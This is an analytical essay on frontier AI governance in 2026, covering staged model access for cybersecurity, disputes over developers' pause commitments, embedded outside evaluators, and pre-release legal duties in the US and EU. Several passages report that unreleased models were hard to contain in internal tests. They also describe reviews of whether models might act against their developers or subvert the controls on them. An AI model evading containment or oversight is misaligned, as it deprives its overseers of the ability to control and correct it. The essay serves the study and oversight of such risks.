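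Competition strengthens this objection. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers could release theirs without safeguards against misuse. If so, defenders have only a short time to repair their software before attackers get similar tools, and every month of delay shortens that time.

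The objection is strong against withholding a model from everyone, but much weaker against giving defenders access first. It also applies less to biology, because a maintainer can release a software fix within days, while nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly.

### How staged access has worked

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme began with about 50 organisations in April 2026. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each new partner to meet Anthropic's security standards before giving it access.

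*Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update from 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had already found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Progress there was much slower. These were the figures for high- and critical-severity flaws at the time of the update:

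| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security experts had checked them | 1,752 |
| The experts found them to be real | 1,587 |
| The experts agreed that they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic reported without checking them first, because maintainers had asked it to. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic gave three reasons: many reports were still within the usual 90 days before disclosure, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

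The first reason has become less convincing with time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, examined Anthropic's record of its findings as of November. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The reports also varied in quality. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

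Anthropic's record of 217 fixes evidently leaves out many repairs that partners made to their own code, since Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws by May. The trade press, including Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, mistook the 217 for the whole project's total.

Staged access seems to have worked well where organisations with the model owned the software that needed fixing, and badly where someone else had to make the repairs. Anthropic has evidence of the same difference from another product. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general release, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributed the speed largely to customers fixing their own code.

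Volunteers often do part of the extra work that a frontier model creates. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid people do most of the sorting and patching of security reports for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. The security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped work from 17 September to 6 October to rest. It still published 34 flaws in September, its highest monthly total so far. These volunteers never agreed to take on work created by a frontier model, and Anthropic's careful access rules did not spare them this work.

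People with more resources than maintainers can do some of the work of checking AI bug reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Maintainers can act on such reports without first working out whether they are real.

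If repairs are the bottleneck, delaying general release harms defenders less than the objection implies, since another thousand people finding flaws would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed ones. But the model can write patches too, and many Glasswing partners use it for that. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most about a thousandth of that number. Staged access is therefore a good way to protect the most important software, but only a temporary solution for everyone else.

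### The dispute over Anthropic's pause commitment

A developer that slows down may also fall behind its rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping its 2023 commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It kept its existing protections.

The old commitment had an exception. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic loosened them on those grounds, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

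Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that if one company paused, less careful developers would take the lead, and the company would lose influence and some of its ability to do safety research. He thinks some rivals close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

The argument depends heavily on how long the pause would last. The old policy appeared to require Anthropic to protect future models against theft by state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance it would need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to put it in place in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting deployment so severely that it would have a similar effect.

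A second argument is that a rule requiring a company to stop work once a model crosses a threshold gives its staff a strong reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky reports having felt this pressure, but maintains that it did not lead Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His admission is believable because it doesn't flatter the company. But the same pressure exists wherever a safeguard is expensive and the company judges its own model. If the company didn't have to stop work, its staff could more easily admit that a model is dangerous, but the company could also more easily release it.

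Karnofsky also points to the long period in which a developer cannot show whether its model is safe or dangerous. Anthropic spent more than nine months in that position after it released Claude Opus 4. A company that stopped work during such a period would have little evidence to persuade others to stop, and might look alarmist.

Critics reply that the commitment was useful even if Anthropic never paused. Williams and Freund argue that, with the commitment in place, releasing a model without adequate protections would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation and drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. They doubt that the reaction would be the same if Anthropic admitted in a Risk Report that the risk was unacceptable but defended the release. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, had already described risk thresholds as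 one of the only ways companies might refuse to release a model.

Others are more concerned about trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Still, Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change before it needed the exception. Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held to account for having made the promise. He says Anthropic employees called the policy binding more than a dozen times.

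Anthropic had changed a promise before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely (2025) found that the company released Opus 4 with third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Lovely pointed out that the tests meant to warn when a model was approaching those thresholds were still missing.

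Both sides agree that the old policy changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky credits it with getting many teams to work together on strong defences against jailbreaks, which they might not otherwise have built. The two sides disagree about whether the policy could have kept working when the next requirement was far harder to meet. Karnofsky thinks an ambitious target motivates people only while they believe they can reach it. That seems right about engineers, but the policy was also a promise to the public about what would happen if the engineers failed.

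Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, disliked the change at first and later came to favour it moderately. They had never thought a pause very likely, and the exception had always made it conditional. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little risk, even if that was untrue. They therefore prefer a company that is open about its constraints to one that maintains commitments it will not follow.

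They also object that rivals may weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as the excuse, without copying its new reports. They say Anthropic could have made promises that cost less to keep and did not depend on its competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. If the company believes that no developer can solve the problem alone, they argue, it should push harder for regulation.

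### Whether slowing down gives away the lead

Some researchers think the competition argument overstates how much a slower leader would lose. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies behind the leaders copy them. If US companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The US lead might then shrink by less than the length of the delay.

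Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US leads China mainly because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI, an advantage that a slowdown would not take away. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including China pooling its computing power and the collapse of US export controls.

Both arguments are about a whole country slowing down, so they do not apply to Karnofsky's worry about a single company. If Anthropic paused alone, OpenAI and Google would keep their chips and customers. They might lose a little from having one fewer leader to learn from, but they could hire Anthropic's researchers who wanted to keep working. The arguments are a good reason for a government to slow every developer under its control at once. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government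 to support an international effort to develop the means for such a slowdown.

### OpenAI's August slowdown as a test

Six months after Anthropic dropped its commitment, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals to agree to do the same. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. It still released Astra 27 days after it first suspected the model had Critical capability, so a leading developer can evidently slow down for a few weeks and remain competitive.

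The slowdown also gives the critics some support. OpenAI's written promise to halt development at the Critical level may have made the restrictions on Astra easier to defend inside the company. But OpenAI had also just had a serious security failure, and might have acted the same way without the promise.

There was political pressure too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a news report on the congressman's website, reports that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own and that US lawmakers were stepping up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A company that slows down while lawmakers are pursuing such a bill is not acting purely out of restraint, and it may even have avoided a greater expense.

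The events of August give mixed support to Karnofsky's argument about honesty. OpenAI did declare that Astra had reached its highest threshold, even though its policy attached heavy consequences to that finding. But it had already tightened its controls by then, so the declaration probably required little more of it. A harder test would be a case where a company had to announce the danger before tightening its controls, and stop work as a result.

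The slowdown was also partial: OpenAI paused some training for two weeks but kept using AI in its research. Fortune quotes OpenAI's estimate that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. Some of that effort presumably went into the security repairs, but a rival would have been wrong to assume that OpenAI's research had stopped.

OpenAI's two-week pause was very short compared with the delays people in this debate have in mind. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that their plan to move computing power away from capability research would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think even that would most likely be too little to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

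The cost of each extra week of delay probably rises, at least until the company has lost most of what it could lose, so multiplying the cost of two weeks by 26 won't give the cost of a year. Few business customers would change supplier over a two-week delay, which they might not even notice. Over a year, they would have time to switch, investors could lose patience, and rivals could release several new models.

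The events of August therefore provide little evidence about the long pause that Karnofsky thought the old policy would require. A better test would be a developer holding back a finished model for many months while a competitor sold one just as capable. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would ever do this, and has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if it pauses for an extended period at real cost to itself.

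## Who can check the decision and who answers for harm

If Anthropic held back a finished model for months, outsiders would mostly have to take its word for it. The restrictions that matter most while a capability is uncertain are the hardest to check, because only people with inside access can see whether a training run has stopped or whether copying the weights requires two people's approval. By contrast, anyone can read a disclaimer, and anyone with an account can test a filter by sending it a forbidden request.

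At a briefing that Gioino reported on, Alan Chan of GovAI said of AI companies, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." He also doubted that the tests companies publish before a release reflect how those companies have used the model.

Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking only the finished model could not have caught that year's testing incidents, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Someone who has only the finished model can't tell whether the company's monitors covered every training run, or how staff responded to alarms.

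### Risk reports and the people who review them

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives outsiders a first look at these procedures. It discusses unreleased models, monitoring of internal use and the review before staff get a new model. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which might catch mistakes but is hardly independent.

METR has reviewed several of these reports. In May, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in the February report, which left out Mythos Preview. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged only after the model's release. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right conclusion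 with an inadequate argument.

The next review, in October, covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

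Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If limited ability is the main reason for the low risk, the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

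The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the company determines whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. An outside reviewer can't overrule that decision, but it can tell the public that the decision is in doubt.

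### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI, but Anthropic began first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions.

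Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access"; Сизов, 2026). It encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture.

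Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had a wider right to redact this assessment and could remove anything not already public. It did not redact the main conclusions about risk, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern for anyone who fears a race, although the information is also valuable to Anthropic as a trade secret. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

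Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against this sort of secrecy a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra (2026) writes that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly, so investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Publishing the evidence, and not just a verdict, makes it easier for rival companies to copy methods that work, for outside scientists to help set standards, and for anyone to tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

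Some critics object to the evaluators themselves. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its published criticisms suggest that it remains critical despite these ties. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank has no power to remove those examiners.

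OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, the stages outsiders could previously see least.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

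Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It is taking no payment and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

These arrangements go well beyond a conventional outside test, such as the one METR (2026) ran on GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement. The table compares five checks.

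| Check | What the outsiders can see | What can keep findings from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The finished model, a "railfree" version and its unedited reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did not |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Redactions in set categories |
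| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Redactions, and limits on using what staff say |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected alignment tests | Redactions, and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |

The ban in the last row is a serious limit. If Transluce finds a problem in a model that OpenAI uses but has not released, it can tell the board committee but not the public. That may be enough to get the problem fixed, but outsiders can't judge whether the problem was fixed.

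The rules on talking to staff could matter even more. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried employee may never make contact if OpenAI will hear about it. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

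Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The programme offers less than Altman promised in September but much more than OpenAI allowed in June, and no law required it.

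Outsiders can also compare several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. Joint studies give a company less reason to fear that candour will make it look worse than rivals that stay silent.

### Warnings from staff

Employees can see things that an assessor with six weeks of access will miss. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills for *AI employees sound alarm* (2026). They said many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, and that these models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some feared executives would put profit first.

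Anonymous accounts like these are hard to weigh because two dozen people may not speak for thousands of colleagues, and readers can't examine the tests behind the claims. The companies did not dismiss the concern, though. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

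California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives legal protection to some of these employees, namely those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These provisions don't cover an engineer who notices a problem but has no safety role, or a conversation with a journalist. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

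### Which legal duties apply before release

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

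A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that these summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

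An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments, but legislators made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty for each violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

The law also doesn't require any particular safeguard, and officials can't use it to stop a training run. A company with a vague framework can comply more easily than one with a strict framework. The law does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company that announced a pause it had not carried out could therefore break the law.

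New York's RAISE Act will largely follow California's wording when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, where California usually allows 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators originally passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, which was the part most likely to change a decision about a model that may be dangerous.

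The EU's AI Act can apply at an earlier stage. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, which can happen during or before training. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before the rules applied have until August 2027 to comply.

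The code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at chosen points during development. They also agree to secure the model's weights, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model at about the time of release and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

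The Act's requirements are less clear for a model that never leaves the company. One article exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But under the Act's preamble, models with systemic risk are always subject to the relevant obligations, even though other models used purely internally are exempt. A developer could argue that its internal model is still under development, and the Commission could respond that staff have been using it for real work for months.

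OpenAI's compliance document for California and the EU includes an approval step for release and, "where applicable", for continued development and internal use. At least some of the company's legal process therefore covers decisions made before launch.

| Rules | What they require before release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework covering internal use, and confidential summaries of its risks | In force since January 2026 |
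| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notification at a computing threshold, and risk assessment during development for signatories of the code | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US federal framework | Voluntary government access shortly before release | In use, but largely secret |

### The June withdrawal

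The federal government has no general power to license AI models, but in June 2026 it showed that it could force one off the market. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

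The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that companies now face licensing in practice. That conclusion is plausible because a company that has seen the government withdraw a rival's product will probably hesitate to refuse a request, even one described as voluntary.

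The government could do this so quickly because Anthropic ran the models on its own service and had not published their weights. But export controls are an awkward way to deal with safety because they govern who may receive a technology and don't specify what evidence would show that a model is safe enough. In principle, they can also restrict access within a company, because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export.

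Outsiders can see even less of the government's process than of the companies'. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. If officials clear a model, the public can't tell whether they tested it thoroughly, tested it badly or ran out of time.

### Why a warning may not protect the developer in court

People who are harmed can ask a court to check a developer's decision afterwards. US product liability law treats safe design and adequate warnings as separate duties. The best-known summary of this law is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. It isn't binding, and states differ in how far they follow it.

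Under section 2, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. A product can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate. A manufacturer can meet its duty on design and still fail its duty to warn, or the reverse.

Under comment l to that section, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a risk by design generally has to do so, even if it could warn people instead. Warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", for much the same reasons as in machine safety.

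The comment gives the example of a worker on a garbage truck who loses his balance and gets his foot caught in the compacting machinery. The truck has a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. The worker can still argue that the truck needed a guard, because a warning can't stop someone from slipping.

US law used to give warnings more weight. The previous Restatement, from 1965, let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning, and did not count a product as defective if it was safe when the warning was followed. Under that approach, a developer might have argued that its model was safe for everyone who obeyed the terms of use.

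Suppose the hypothetical developer releases its hacking model without a filter, under terms of use that forbid attacks. Someone uses the model to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient is injured. The patient could argue that a filter was a reasonable alternative design, and could point to competitors that already use one. The developer could not answer that argument by citing its terms of use, which also would not bind the patient, who never accepted them.

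The patient would still face serious obstacles. The court might decide that the model is a service or a form of speech rather than a product. The developer would blame the attacker, whose crime came between the release and the injury. The patient would also have to show that a filter would probably have stopped the attack, and a filter that also blocked many honest security researchers might not count as a reasonable alternative.

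The developer's own documents could be important evidence in such a lawsuit. If the developer stated in a system card that tests could not rule out a dangerous capability, that is good evidence that it foresaw the risk. A drawback of relying on lawsuits is that this gives companies a reason to write less. But a developer that took precautions could use the same document to show that it acted carefully on what it knew.

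Courts have only begun to apply these ideas to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the Character.AI app was a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, a family claims both defective design and failure to warn after another teenager's suicide.

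These cases concern chatbots that allegedly harmed their own users. No court appears to have decided whether a developer is liable when an attacker uses its model to harm someone else, or whether a developer that fails to rule out a dangerous capability has a legal duty to restrict the model.

### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

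A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider instructions and warnings, but according to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, so a "use at your own risk" clause would not defeat a claim.

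The company also remains fully liable to the patient if a defect and an attacker's actions together cause the harm, though it may be able to recover money from the attacker. The patient would still have to prove the defect, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that a technically complex product was defective.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and they can do so for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it solely for work, and for lost or corrupted data that they don't use for work at all. The injured patient could therefore sue under the directive, but the hospital could not use it to recover its lost income.

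Liability under both the directive and the Restatement depends on a product reaching other people. The directive exempts a manufacturer that has not put the product on the market or into service, and the Restatement applies to sellers and distributors. If a model under development breaks into another company's systems, the victim would generally have to prove negligence or find some other legal basis. A developer can therefore face stricter liability for a model it sells with a filter than for a more dangerous one it uses only internally. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

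### Should the law regulate development?

People who want stronger rules think safeguards should begin before release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants them to cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Chan similarly complained about companies using models internally before much safety testing.

Rules that apply mainly at release may also encourage companies to keep their strongest models for themselves. According to Mills, people inside the leading companies are already debating whether to do this for safety reasons. It would protect the public from malicious customers, but the company would still use the model to do research, write code and perhaps build its successor, with fewer outsiders watching.

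Opponents of development rules reasonably worry that inspections could expose secrets. An inspector who finds a weakness in the protection of a model's weights can also leak it, and every extra person with access is another target for spies. Anthropic's redactions in November show that even a company that invites evaluators in considers some of its methods too sensitive to publish. Confidential reporting reduces this problem, but the public then has to trust the officials who read the reports.

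Official review during training could also cause delays. A 30-day review before release happens once for each model, but a developer makes many decisions during training, including urgent safety repairs, and waiting for an official each time could stop the work altogether. The developer might avoid useful tests if an unclear result would trigger another month of review.

The objection to licensing has been stronger since June. Officials who can withhold permission can use that power to punish a company they dislike or protect one they favour, and secrecy makes this hard to detect. Supporters of regulation can fairly reply that the government acted without a licensing law. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might give companies more protection than they had when the Commerce Department intervened.

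Much of this disagreement disappears if the law requires developers to report information instead of getting permission. A developer could be required to tell a regulator within a few days that its tests failed to rule out a dangerous capability, and to list the restrictions it had put in place. Anthropic supported SB 53, so it evidently thinks a developer can accept some duties of this kind. Such a report would take little time, and the developer could file it before anyone agreed that the capability was real. If developers needed a licence to continue training, officials would have to decide whether the capability was real, often with the same inconclusive tests that had left the developer unsure.
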